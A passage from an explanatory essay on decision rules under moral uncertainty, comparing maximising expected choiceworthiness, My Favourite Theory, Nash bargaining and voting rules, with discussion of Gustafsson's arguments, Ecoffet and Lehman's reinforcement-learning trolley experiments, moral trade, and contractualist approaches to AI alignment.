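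An agent that does keep to a lifelong bargain will act much like a follower of MEC. If lotteries are available, a Pareto optimal plan maximises some weighted sum of the theories' scores. In the Nash solution, each theory's weight is its credence divided by its gain over the disagreement point. Both theories have a weight of 0.5/19 in Jenny's case, so she could make each choice separately by picking the option with the highest total score.

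The bargain thus produces an exchange rate that the agent can use throughout its life. But the rate depends on which choices the agent expects to face. If it forecasts them badly, it will use the wrong rate from the start, including in decisions about killing.

### A plan that is worse on every theory

My Favourite Theory uses no lotteries or bargains. Its defenders once counted it an advantage that nobody could exploit its followers through a series of choices, but Gustafsson now rejects the theory because of a closely related fault.

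His agent starts with a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories. She knows that a newly published paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but not for which. Suppose that reading it will raise her credence in the favoured theory to 0.6. (Gustafsson allows any rise of less than 0.25.) She will then face one of two choices, depending on what the paper says:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
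| **If the paper supports theory 1** | | |
| One-sided option | 5 | 1 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 |
| **If the paper supports theory 2** | | |
| One-sided option | 1 | 5 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 |

Under My Favourite Theory she takes the one-sided option in either case, because it scores 5 on the theory she now favours. Before she reads the paper, her credence that theory 1 is true and the paper supports it is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. So if theory 1 is true, the chance that the paper supports it is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. On theory 1, her plan therefore has an expected score of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always compromising scores 4. The figures for theory 2 are the same.

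The agent follows her favourite theory and so adopts a plan that is worse on both theories than another available plan. The problem remains even if the theories share no common unit, because each comparison is between two plans' scores on the same theory.

Many other rules fail in the same way. When two theories disagree about two options, an agent follows the more probable theory if she uses the Borda rule, does whatever is most likely to be right, or normalises over the options at hand. Gustafsson argues that this is unavoidable for an agent who refuses to compare stakes across theories, because she has only her credences to go on.

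He overlooks lotteries here, but allowing them does not help much. With the anti-utopia point as the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives the one-sided option a 60 per cent chance in each choice. That plan has an expected score of 3.64 on both theories, still below 4.

MEC avoids the fault at any fixed exchange rate. Suppose a unit on theory 2 is worth *k* units on theory 1. After a paper that supports theory 1, the agent prefers the one-sided option only if *k* is below 0.5. After a paper that supports theory 2, she prefers it only if *k* is above 2, so no single rate leads her to take it both times. Someone who follows My Favourite Theory behaves as if the rate changed with the evidence. Under MEC, as under Critch's policy for several principals, evidence changes the weights but not the original units.

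Gustafsson still thinks that exchange rates between theories are arbitrary, but he concludes that MEC might be the best approach available as long as the agent never changes her rate. This is a reason for Jane to have some rate and keep it, but it doesn't help her choose one.

### What the argument assumes

In the first case, the agent's options depend on which theory the paper supports, which may seem odd. Gustafsson's second case removes this dependence. The agent reads the paper, and then an unrelated chance event decides which of two choices she faces. In one, she can take an option that scores 7 on the first theory and 1 on the second, or a compromise that scores 6 on both. In the other, the compromise is the same, but the alternative scores 1 on the first theory and 7 on the second. With the same credences as before, following her favourite theory has an expected score of 5.3 on each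 theory, while always compromising scores 6.

A critic might also object to the figure of 0.6 and insist that, whichever theory is true, the paper is equally likely to support either one. My Favourite Theory's plan in the first case would still do worse, scoring 3 against 4. Gustafsson rejects this calculation because it would count against MEC as well. He changes the scores so that the one-sided option gets 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other, the alternative gets 2 and 6, and the paper raises the agent's credence to 0.75. Under MEC she takes the one-sided option each time, since its expected score is 4 and the alternative's is 3. If the paper were equally likely to support either theory, this plan would score 3 on each theory and the opposite plan would score 4, so MEC would seem to be at fault.

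The theories must also measure how much better one option is than another. A theory that only ranks outcomes doesn't determine whether getting the second-best outcome for certain is better than a 60 per cent chance of the best and a 40 per cent chance of the worst. MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule for theories that only rank, so the argument mostly doesn't count against that use of it.

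A defender has most reason to dispute *decision-tree separability*, the assumption that what an agent should do now does not depend on options that are no longer open to her. Without it, she could choose a whole plan before reading the paper and then stick to it (*resolute choice*). When she chooses the plan, theory 1 recommends taking the one-sided option only if the paper supports theory 1, and theory 2 recommends the reverse. Neither recommends taking it in both cases, so My Favourite Theory no longer leads her to the bad plan. If she applies the Borda rule, equal-range normalisation or the Nash solution to whole plans, she compromises in both cases.

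Gustafsson objects that a resolute agent ignores moral evidence. This is partly unfair, because the agent's plan can include a separate instruction for each conclusion she might find in the paper. But she weighs those instructions by the credences she had before reading it, which would be hard to defend if the paper left her almost certain of one theory.

He also objects that nothing makes the moment of planning special. Two people who now have the same credences and options might have to act differently because they made their plans at different times. He objects similarly to a proposal by MacAskill and colleagues to normalise over all possible options, weighted by how probable the agent originally thought each one was. That would keep the exchange rate constant, but her decision today would depend on probabilities she may have given up long ago.

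An agent can sometimes avoid these objections by removing the later choice instead of resisting it. Jenny could put her $1 million in an irrevocable trust for reducing extinction risk before she decides whether to kill. She would then have no later decision that her old options could influence. The grants officer's clients can also write a plan into her contract. But an agent can bind herself only over choices she foresees, and few people could list the moral choices they will face next year.

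### Tossing the coin again

The Nash solution has another inconsistency, which appears even if the agent learns nothing new about ethics. Riedener's argument for MEC used Independence, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. This axiom implies that a gamble between two equally good options is as good as either one.

Suppose Jane has equal credence in her two value systems and can choose only between A, which scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and C, which scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second. Measured from the anti-utopia point, each option has a Nash product of zero, so neither is better than the other. A fair coin toss between them has an expected score of 0.5 on both value systems and a product of 0.5, so it is better than either option alone. This violates Independence.

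Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not treat the violation as an objection in itself, since any rule that really differs from MEC must break at least one axiom of expected utility theory. But it causes trouble when the rule is applied repeatedly. Suppose Jane tosses the coin and it selects A. Before she sends the money, she can reconsider. A has a product of zero and another toss has a product of 0.5, so if she applies the rule afresh she should toss again, and then again. Even if every toss used up 1 per cent of her money, another toss would have a higher product than accepting the result, although each toss lowers her expected score on both value systems.

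A sensible reply is that C has had its chance. People accept this about fair lotteries, where the loser cannot demand a second draw. But this reply makes Jane's decision depend on an option she has already used up, so she has to give up decision-tree separability here too.

### An early trial with artificial agents

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, tested two voting rules on simple artificial agents. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to earn as much numerical reward as it can. Ecoffet and Lehman replaced the single reward with a utilitarian score, which counted everyone harmed, and a deontological score, which counted only harm the agent caused. Their agent moved around a small grid while a trolley rolled towards a group of one to ten people. It could divert the trolley into a bystander by standing on a switch.

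Three further grids added a large man whom the agent could push in front of the trolley, a guard it first had to lie to, and a "doomsday" option that harmed a great many people. The experiments are small. Ecoffet and Lehman ran each variant once and, where training did not settle, picked the result that looked most representative to them. They hoped others would try more realistic settings. Later papers on related questions include *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), which cites their work and is about utilitarianism and contractualism, and *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025).

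The first rule, *Nash voting*, is named after the Nash equilibrium and is not the Nash bargaining solution. A separate neural network votes on behalf of each theory. Both networks get the same budget of votes for a whole run, and the program multiplies each network's votes by the credence in its theory. At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest total. The scheme resembles the grants officer's auction, and it fails when there is only one decision. Each network then uses all its votes on its favourite action, so the agent follows the more probable theory however many people are on the track. When a run contained two trolleys and the second group's size was unknown, the networks saved votes for the second decision if the first group was small, which made the agent somewhat sensitive to stakes.

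Nash voting also almost never produced a compromise. In the grid with the large man, the scores were:

| | Utilitarian | Deontological |
|---|---|---|
| Push the large man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley into two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing (*X* people harmed) | −*X* | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is an attractive compromise when *X* is large, but the agent either pushed the man or did nothing. It sometimes diverted the trolley when Ecoffet and Lehman trained the networks without information about which theory they were competing against, because the networks were then less able to vote tactically.

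*Variance voting*, the second rule, prevents tactical voting because the program sets each theory's votes equal to its expected scores, normalised by their variance. Ecoffet and Lehman average the variance over all the situations the agent meets, so a theory's votes are larger when a choice matters more than usual according to that theory. The agent responded to stakes and often compromised.

It went wrong when they added the doomsday option, which scores −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. The agent never chose doomsday, but having it as an option often changed the agent's choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing, just as the migraine research changed Abdullah's decision. A one-step calculation from their scores suggests that, without the doomsday option, the agent diverts the trolley from ten people if its credence in utilitarianism is above about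 37 per cent. With the option, the threshold is about 78 per cent. The program could delete an option that is worse on both theories, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that a third theory that favoured doomsday would bring the option back, however little credence the agent gave that theory.

In the grid with the guard, the agent planned badly. When trained with Q-learning, a standard method, it often lied to the guard and then did not push the man. That is worse than doing nothing on the deontological theory and no better on the utilitarian one. Q-learning estimated each theory's prospects as if that theory would control every later step, so the utilitarian votes for lying were too high, and the deontological votes won at the next step. Ecoffet and Lehman largely fixed this by basing the estimates on what the agent would actually do next. The same fix would not help Gustafsson's agent, who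 already knows what she will choose after reading the paper.

Variance voting can also fail to settle on any policy. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case in which the agent's first move determines which situations it faces later, and so changes the variances. Whichever move it makes, the new variances favour the other one, so training keeps switching between them. A fixed exchange rate would prevent this because it would not depend on the agent's behaviour. Nash voting was even less stable. In one experiment with repeated choices, it was unclear whether any stable outcome existed.

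Ecoffet and Lehman decided against rules that draw lots between theories, partly because a theory with very low credence is likely to win a draw eventually. In one example, an agent can press a button that permanently shuts down the internet, and only a theory with 0.1 per cent credence favours pressing it. If the agent draws lots at every step, the chance that it has pressed the button is about 63 per cent after 1,000 steps and over 99 per cent after 5,000. An agent would run the same risk if it applied the Nash solution separately to each two-way choice, with the anti-utopia point as the disagreement point. An agent could instead draw once and follow the winning theory from then on, but Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that this would be enough, because many teams might deploy such agents and each agent would make its own draw.

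## Whether moral doubt and disagreement between people are the same problem

Most of the rules discussed so far apply both to Jane, who is unsure which moral theory is true, and to the grants officer, whose clients disagree. If their problems are the same, anything economists have proved about voters and bargainers also helps someone with moral doubts. Otherwise, a rule may suit only one of them.

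### The case for sameness

MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, describes both problems as a search for "the best compromise". A group needs one between people with competing preferences, and a morally uncertain person needs one between theories with competing recommendations. The parts of the two problems match up closely:

| Jane | The grants officer |
|---|---|
| Moral theories | Clients |
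| Choiceworthiness | Utility |
| Credences | Shares of influence |
| Comparisons between theories | Comparisons between people |
| MEC | A weighted sum of the clients' utilities |

Some proofs carry over too. Riedener's argument for MEC resembles Harsanyi's theorem about groups, and the Nash solution works on any table of scores, wherever they come from. However, a proof is useful in a new setting only if its assumptions are reasonable there. The officer respects her clients' unanimous preferences partly because they are her clients. Jane's reason to respect unanimity among her theories is instead that one of them is probably true.

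MacAskill mentions two differences between moral doubt and disagreement among people, and thinks he can handle both. First, moral theories do not all count equally, which a weighted vote can accommodate. Second, an agent may have credence both in a theory that only ranks options and in one that measures how far apart they are, whereas economists usually assume that everyone's preferences contain the same kind of information.

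His objection to Condorcet methods suggests a deeper difference between moral doubt and disagreement. These methods work badly when the number of voters changes. That rarely matters in elections, but the equivalent for a person in doubt is a change in credences, which happens often. So even on his account, the best rule for a group may not be the best rule for someone in doubt.

### What the weights depend on

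If someone shows that the main argument for value system 2 rests on a mistake, Jane should lower her credence in it. The officer should perhaps tell her second client about the mistake, but if he is not persuaded, he keeps his 40 per cent of the influence because his contract guarantees it. If the first client then doubles her contribution, so that the clients have paid in 120 and 40, she may be entitled to 75 per cent of the influence, but the extra money does not make her values more likely to be correct.

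Copies should also affect the two kinds of weight differently. If Jane lists value system 2 twice, she has learned nothing, and a good rule should ignore the change. But suppose a third client joins who has the same values as the second and contributes the same amount. The contributions are now 60, 40 and 40, and it seems fair for value system 2's share of the influence to rise from 40 to 57 per cent. Ignoring copies, known as clone independence, is a sensible requirement for theories, but if it were applied to people, a thousand people with the same values would together have no more influence than one.

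If Jane learned for certain which moral theory was true, her problem would be completely solved. She could follow that theory and ignore the others with no moral loss. If the officer learned for certain that her second client was wrong about ethics, he would still be her client, and he would still lose out if she gave everything to the pills.

The two problems affect each other. If thoughtful people disagree with Jane, she has a reason to be less confident. But their disagreement matters to her as evidence. Once she has adjusted her credences to account for it, she doesn't owe them any further influence over her donation.

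### Lying about preferences

Jane knows how her theories rank the options. The officer has to ask her clients, and they may have a reason to lie.

In the three-option case, the Borda rule selects A by 1.2 points to 1.0 for B if both clients rank the options honestly. The second client prefers B to A, so he can gain by pretending that B is his favourite. B then gets 1.4 points and wins. The first client might foresee this and pretend that B is her last choice. If the second client does lie, A wins again. But if he ranks honestly, C wins with 1.4 points, which is the first client's worst outcome.

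Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that this problem is almost unavoidable. The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem* applies to rules that always pick a single winner from voters' rankings, without using chance, where at least three options can win. If no voter can ever gain by misreporting her ranking, the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular voter always gets her favourite among the options that can win.

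A random dictator rule removes the incentive to misreport preferences. The officer draws one client at random, with odds of 60 to 40, and does whatever that client ranks first. A client's ranking matters only if she is drawn, and she then gets her first choice, so she cannot gain by naming anything except her real favourite.

The lottery gives the clients no reason to lie, but their expected scores are 0.6 and 0.4, while B would give each of them 0.7. Gibbard showed in 1977 that such a loss is hard to avoid when there are at least three options, because any rule that uses chance, is immune to lying, and never picks an option that everyone ranks below some other option must be a random dictatorship.

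Clients who distrust each other may think this drawback is worth accepting, but Jane has no reason to accept it. One of the best arguments for a random dictator is that it gives people no reason to lie about their preferences. That argument doesn't support the lottery that Kaczmarek and colleagues considered for the bystander at the trolley, because he is weighing moral theories and there is no one to lie to him.

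Jane can still deceive herself. If she likes meat, she may find an argument against vegetarianism more convincing than she should. That would distort her credences rather than her theories' rankings, and no voting rule would protect her from it. Tactical voting can also return if an agent learns to win on a theory's behalf, as the neural networks did in Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments.

### Trade between people with different values

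Two people whose values conflict can sometimes both gain by making a deal. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) gives the example of Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives 10 per cent of his income to help the global poor, but he eats meat because he finds it slightly more convenient and does not think animals matter morally. They agree that he will become a vegetarian and that she will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Victoria roughly doubles her impact on animal suffering at a modest cost, and Paul raises several hundred dollars a year for the poor by changing his diet. Each thinks the deal makes the world better, though neither has changed their moral views.

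People can trade even when they are on opposite sides of an issue. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. If the campaigns are equally effective, the donations cancel out. Both also think well of the charity Oxfam, so by each person's values it would be better to give the combined $2,000 to Oxfam instead.

The deal can still be worth making if the two donors disagree somewhat about the facts. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Rebecca then sees the two campaign donations together as equivalent to $500 for her own side. She should still accept the deal if she thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to her campaign.

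Bargaining between imagined delegates draws on this idea. Kaczmarek and colleagues cite Ord's work when they discuss Procreation, a case in which one of Jane's theories favours a fertility programme and the other favours a contraception programme. The delegates agree to fund malaria nets for the same reason that Rebecca and Christopher agree on Oxfam.

Real traders have to trust each other in two ways. Victoria needs to know that Paul has stopped eating meat and that he would not have stopped anyway. The second is harder to know, because even Paul may be unsure. Ord thinks this second kind of trust is a big obstacle to moral trade. A market in such deals could also encourage bad behaviour, since someone might start eating meat in the hope that others would pay him to stop. Jane has none of these problems, because she carries out both sides of the bargain herself.

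But Ord points out that moral uncertainty has no analogue of the default option in real trades, meaning what will happen if nobody trades. Rebecca and Christopher were about to make opposing donations, whereas Jane controls all her money and has no plan to spend half of it on each programme. Unanimity among her theories rules out that wasteful split, but not giving everything to the fertility programme, which scores 10 on total utilitarianism. The utilitarian representative settles for nets, which score 3, only because the alternative is sharing the money with an opponent. This gives Jane a reason to choose the nets only if she already accepts that each theory owns part of her money.

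A person can also have conflicting values without being in doubt. In another of Ord's examples, Alex would love to fly from Boston to Paris but worries about the carbon emissions. He decides to fly and pay to offset twice as much carbon as the flight produces, which is better than staying at home both for his own enjoyment and for the climate. Alex is sure that he cares about both, so the compromise gives him more of what he wants, whichever theory is true. Jane can't say the same of her donation, because one of her theories may be mistaken about what is worth having.

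### When a principal can walk away

The officer's clients can end the arrangement. Suppose they contributed 60 and 40 per cent of the money, and each client's score is proportional to what their favourite charity receives. If they fail to agree and spend their money separately, they score 0.6 and 0.4. These are the values of Jane's random dictator point, so the weighted Nash solution is the same lottery as hers, with an 88 per cent chance of B. But here the values are based on a prediction of what the clients would actually do.

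Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, warns that a Pareto optimal policy can still give a principal less than her *best alternative to a negotiated agreement* (BATNA), which is what she could get by walking away. An agent that served only the first principal would be Pareto optimal, but the second principal would have no reason to agree to it.

A party's BATNA is a fact, but the other party may not know it, so there is a temptation to exaggerate it. Critch lists this temptation among the problems his work leaves open. Suppose the second client falsely claims that he could get 0.7 elsewhere. The bargain becomes a 94 per cent chance of B and a 6 per cent chance of C, and his expected score rises from 0.61 to 0.72. If he claims 0.75, no agreement can give him that much and still leave the first client with at least 0.6, so the talks fail and he gets 0.4.

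When Jane treats her moral doubt as bargaining between theories, she does not have to guard against bluffing, but she has to choose the disagreement point (the outcome if bargaining fails) herself. Having to make this choice is a serious weakness in bargaining as an account of moral doubt, and the officer does not face it.

Clients can also consent. If both sign a contract that lets the officer toss a coin, the loser has a reason to accept the result that he would lack if the officer had imposed the toss. Jane cannot get consent from a theory, and she does not wrong a theory by ignoring it. She may, however, wrong those the theory would have protected. For example, if animals matter morally and she ignores that possibility, her choices harm them.

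The officer faces this difficulty too. Her clients might both be indifferent to animals, leaving nobody with a share of influence to represent the animals' interests. Ord acknowledges that a moral trade can make things worse according to people outside it or the true moral theory, though he thinks this is unlikely if people of all views take part. Even if the officer balances her clients' wishes perfectly, she may still have reason to doubt whether what they both want is right, which is the question Jane started with.

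### Updating without doubt

Critch's rule for principals with different beliefs seems to make the two problems alike again, because the principals' weights change in the same way as a Bayesian's credences.

Critch's proof explains why moral doubt and disagreement resemble each other. He imagines a biased coin whose chance of landing heads equals the first principal's weight. If it lands heads, the world works as the first principal believes, and her utilities are the correct ones to pursue. If it lands tails, the second principal's beliefs and utilities take that role. The agent never sees the coin, but its observations are evidence of how the coin landed. Critch shows that a policy is Pareto optimal for the two principals if and only if it is the best policy for this agent under some bias of the coin.

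In his example, Alice is 90 per cent sure that the Four Horsemen will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80 per cent sure that they won't. Alice's weight therefore rises if the Horsemen appear and falls if they don't.

So an agent that serves Alice and Bob can act exactly as if it were unsure whose values were right, even though nobody in the example has that doubt. Alice and Bob may both be certain of their values, and they keep those values whatever happens. Critch calls the imaginary coin a "fiction" and notes that this way of linking what is true to what one ought to pursue is often considered an error.

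A correct prediction can sometimes be evidence for the values of the person who made it. If Alice's values come from the same scripture as her prediction, the arrival of the Horsemen would be some evidence for those values. But rain is no evidence that deworming pills matter more than soup. Jane should therefore not change her credences when it rains, and the officer should change the clients' weights only if they agreed to the rain bet.

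### Principals who are also unsure

Real principals are often unsure which moral theory is right. An agent who serves several of them must then combine each person's theories and also combine views across people, and the result can depend on which she does first.

Suppose the officer's clients have equal influence and consider the same two theories in the three-option case. The first client has 90 per cent credence in theory 1 and 10 per cent in theory 2, and the second client has the reverse. Both use MEC, and both think a unit on theory 2 is worth ten units on theory 1, so theory 2 scores the options 0, 7 and 10. The expected scores are:

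| | First client (90/10) | Second client (10/90) | Averaged credences (50/50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Option B | 1.33 | 6.37 | 3.85 |
| Option C | 1.00 | 9.00 | 5.00 |

If the officer averages her clients' credences and then applies MEC, she chooses C. If she instead lets each client form an overall view and then uses the Nash solution, measuring gains from each client's worst outcome, she chooses B. The worst outcome is A for both clients. B gives them gains of 0.43 and 6.27, with a product of 2.70, while C gives them gains of 0.10 and 8.90, with a product of 0.89. No lottery over the options has a higher product than B.

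The two methods differ because one uses bargaining. If the officer instead added the clients' expected scores in the same units, she would get double the totals in the last column and choose C again. It makes no difference under MEC whether she averages credences before or after calculating each client's scores. Under the Nash solution, the second client's large gain from C cannot make up for the first client's small gain.

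The choice of B also depends on the starting point. Option A is worse than B and C for both clients, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would exclude it before finding the worst scores. The first client's worst remaining option is then C and the second's is B, so the Nash solution becomes a fair coin toss between B and C.

The officer's method should depend on what her clients want from her. If they have asked her to work out what is right, using both their views as evidence, she can reasonably average their credences. If the money is theirs and each wants their own considered view to count, she should bargain, because averaging would replace both views with one that neither client holds.

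She could also suggest that the clients talk first. The first client would prefer C to B if her credence in theory 1 fell below about 81 per cent. If the second client persuaded her to lower it from 90 to 80 per cent, both would want C and would not need a compromise. A compromise can therefore become worse for both people, by their own standards, once they have learned from each other.

The clients might also disagree about how the theories' units compare. If the first client thought the units were equal, her expected scores would be 0.9 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.1 for C. The officer could still bargain between the clients using each one's own scores. But if the officer averaged their credences, she couldn't apply MEC without a way to convert between the theories' units, and the clients wouldn't agree on one.

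### Laws that some people reject

A government faces both problems, because its citizens disagree and its officials may not know who is right. Public reason liberals hold that the state may enforce a law only if it can justify that law to every reasonable person. Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, ask whether moral doubt supports this principle. They assume that a morally uncertain government should maximize expected choiceworthiness (MEC).

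One argument for the principle is that it prevents mistakes. Suppose that, for every possible law, at least one reasonable person correctly judges whether it is justified. A government that enforces only laws no reasonable person rejects will then never enforce an unjustified one. Barrett and Schmidt find this argument inadequate because the government will also fail to enforce many justified laws, and because the argument leaves out how serious each kind of mistake would be.

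They therefore look for reasons to think that wrongly enforcing a law tends to be worse than wrongly failing to enforce one. Many moral theories imply that coercion is wrong in itself, or at least needs a special justification, but no plausible theory implies that failing to coerce is wrong in itself. Public reason liberals may also be right that it is disrespectful to impose laws on people who reasonably reject them. An official who is unsure about these claims should give them some weight.

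The case is strongest if a law needs only to be tolerable to everyone. In Barrett and Schmidt's example, two people agree that having no law on a subject would be disastrous. Of three possible laws, one is acceptable to both people, and each of the other two is great according to one person and disastrous according to the other. If a law had to be everyone's first choice, the government could pass none of them. If a law only has to be tolerable, the government can pass the one acceptable to both, which MEC would probably also favour if each person's view had a credence of about one half. This is the three-option case with having no law added as a fourth option that everyone ranks last.

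The principle works much less well when people disagree about who matters morally. Suppose an official has only 5 per cent credence that it is wrong to raise and kill animals in factory farms. These farms kill more than 100 billion animals a year, so on a simple calculation the expected wrong is as great as that of 5 billion killings that are certainly wrong. Yet some reasonable people think animals have no moral status and would reject any severe restriction on farming. The same problem arises with future generations and people in other countries. Barrett and Schmidt conclude that public justification is a weighty consideration, especially when many people object strongly, but that high moral stakes can override it.

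This conclusion is reasonable if one accepts MEC, but in much of the argument a citizen's objection counts because it is evidence that the law is wrong. A well-informed foreigner's objection then counts too, as Barrett and Schmidt accept, and the objection of a citizen who is obviously mistaken counts for little. By contrast, the objections of the officer's clients matter because she works for them, even when she thinks they are wrong.

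Barrett and Schmidt can partly answer this by having the government give some credence to theories on which it is wrong to override people. Fairness between citizens then becomes one of the moral claims the government is unsure about. This may be the best way to argue that moral doubt is the more basic problem, since MEC can then include any reason for sharing power. But this approach would protect citizens only as far as officials found those theories plausible. People who disagree with their government have good reason to want a protection that does not depend on what officials believe about ethics.

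Governments also face the two-layer problem. Barrett and Schmidt suggest that one might treat a society as having its own credences, but they leave open whose beliefs those should reflect and how to combine them. The officer's choice between B and C shows that the answers could change which laws a government should pass.

### Credences as shares of a population

Some researchers in artificial intelligence already use moral credences to represent the share of people who hold a view. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) use a credence of 0.5 to mean that half of a population endorses a theory, though they note that it could also express one person's confidence in the theory.

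Two groups can both have an average credence of 0.5 in each of two moral theories, yet differ in what their members want. In the original three-option case, with scores of 0, 0.7 and 1 on the second theory, everyone wants B if every member has a credence of 0.5 in each theory and uses MEC. If half the members are certain of one theory and half are certain of the other, half want A and half want C. B may still be a good choice for the divided group, but it is a compromise, and the members need a reason to accept it.

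Szabo and Modgil want an agent to adjust these credences to its circumstances. They imagine a firefighting robot in a burning hospital that has time to save only one of two rooms. One contains an unconscious patient, and the other contains insulin that many diabetics may need if a military blockade continues. The robot can easily apply a rule to rescue people in immediate danger, but it cannot reliably predict how long the blockade will last. Szabo and Modgil therefore reduce the weight of utilitarianism when the robot evaluates the room with the insulin, in their example by a factor of 0.1.

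Because the weights now differ from one option to another, the robot can choose an option that scores worse than another on every theory. Szabo and Modgil show that a broad class of methods, including MEC, allows this once it takes account of context. Suppose the insulin room scores 10 on utilitarianism and 4 on a theory of duties, and the patient's room scores 8 and 3. With equal weights, the patient's room gets 5.5. For the insulin room, the weight of utilitarianism falls from 0.5 to 0.05. Even if the robot rescales the weights to add up to 1, the insulin room gets about 4.5, so the robot saves the patient although both theories favour the insulin.

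Szabo and Modgil compare this with Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. They argue that the result shows the limits of methods that ignore context and is not necessarily a fault in the robot's choice. They have a point, since the robot calculated the scores itself and has reason to distrust one of them. But if the weights represent people, the method cuts the influence of half the population because the robot has a slow processor. It would be better to correct the unreliable score. If the blockade may soon end, the insulin will save fewer lives in expectation, so the robot can lower its utilitarian score without reducing anyone's weight.

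### Simulated agreements

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) start from people rather than moral theories. They draw on *contractualism*, the view that people with different values can settle what to do by considering what they would agree to under suitable conditions. They propose that AI systems should approximate the agreements that the people affected would reach.

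Bringing everyone together to negotiate usually takes too many resources, so the system would choose among methods that need fewer. It could simulate a negotiation using a model of each person, predict what would happen if everyone followed a proposed rule, or apply a rule from an earlier agreement. A self-driving car might follow a rule in ordinary traffic, while a new problem with more at stake might justify a detailed simulation.

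In one version of the proposal, the system chooses the method *m* that maximises

E[ Πᵢ Δ*u*ᵢ(*x*ₘ) − *C*(*m*, *x*ₘ) ]

where *x*ₘ is the arrangement that the method leads to, Δ*u*ᵢ is how much person *i* gains from it compared with not cooperating, Πᵢ is the instruction to multiply everyone's gains together, and *C* is the cost of using the method. The first term is the product from the symmetric Nash solution.

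Subtracting the cost makes the choice depend on the scale of each person's utilities, which the Nash solution was meant to avoid. Suppose a simple rule gives two people gains of 0.8 and 0.5 at a cost of 0.01, and a simulation gives them 0.7 each at a cost of 0.15. Multiplying the gains and subtracting the cost gives 0.39 for the rule and 0.34 for the simulation, so the system uses the rule. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten doesn't change her preferences, but the net values become 3.99 and 4.75, so the system runs the simulation. To compare benefits with costs, Levine and colleagues would need to fix a scale for each person's utilities.

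A simulated negotiation shares features with both Jane's problem and the officer's. The people it represents are real, so there are facts about what they want and what they would do without an agreement. They cannot bluff during the simulation, but they might change their behaviour beforehand if they knew the system was learning their preferences from that behaviour. The system can also be wrong about them, and they may have no chance to correct it.

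Levine and colleagues describe a contract as something people join freely, and they think actual bargaining is especially important in new situations where many parties need a definite agreement. By the same reasoning, the grants officer should ask her clients whether they accept B if she can easily do so, because correctly predicting that they would agree does not give her the authority that their actual agreement would.
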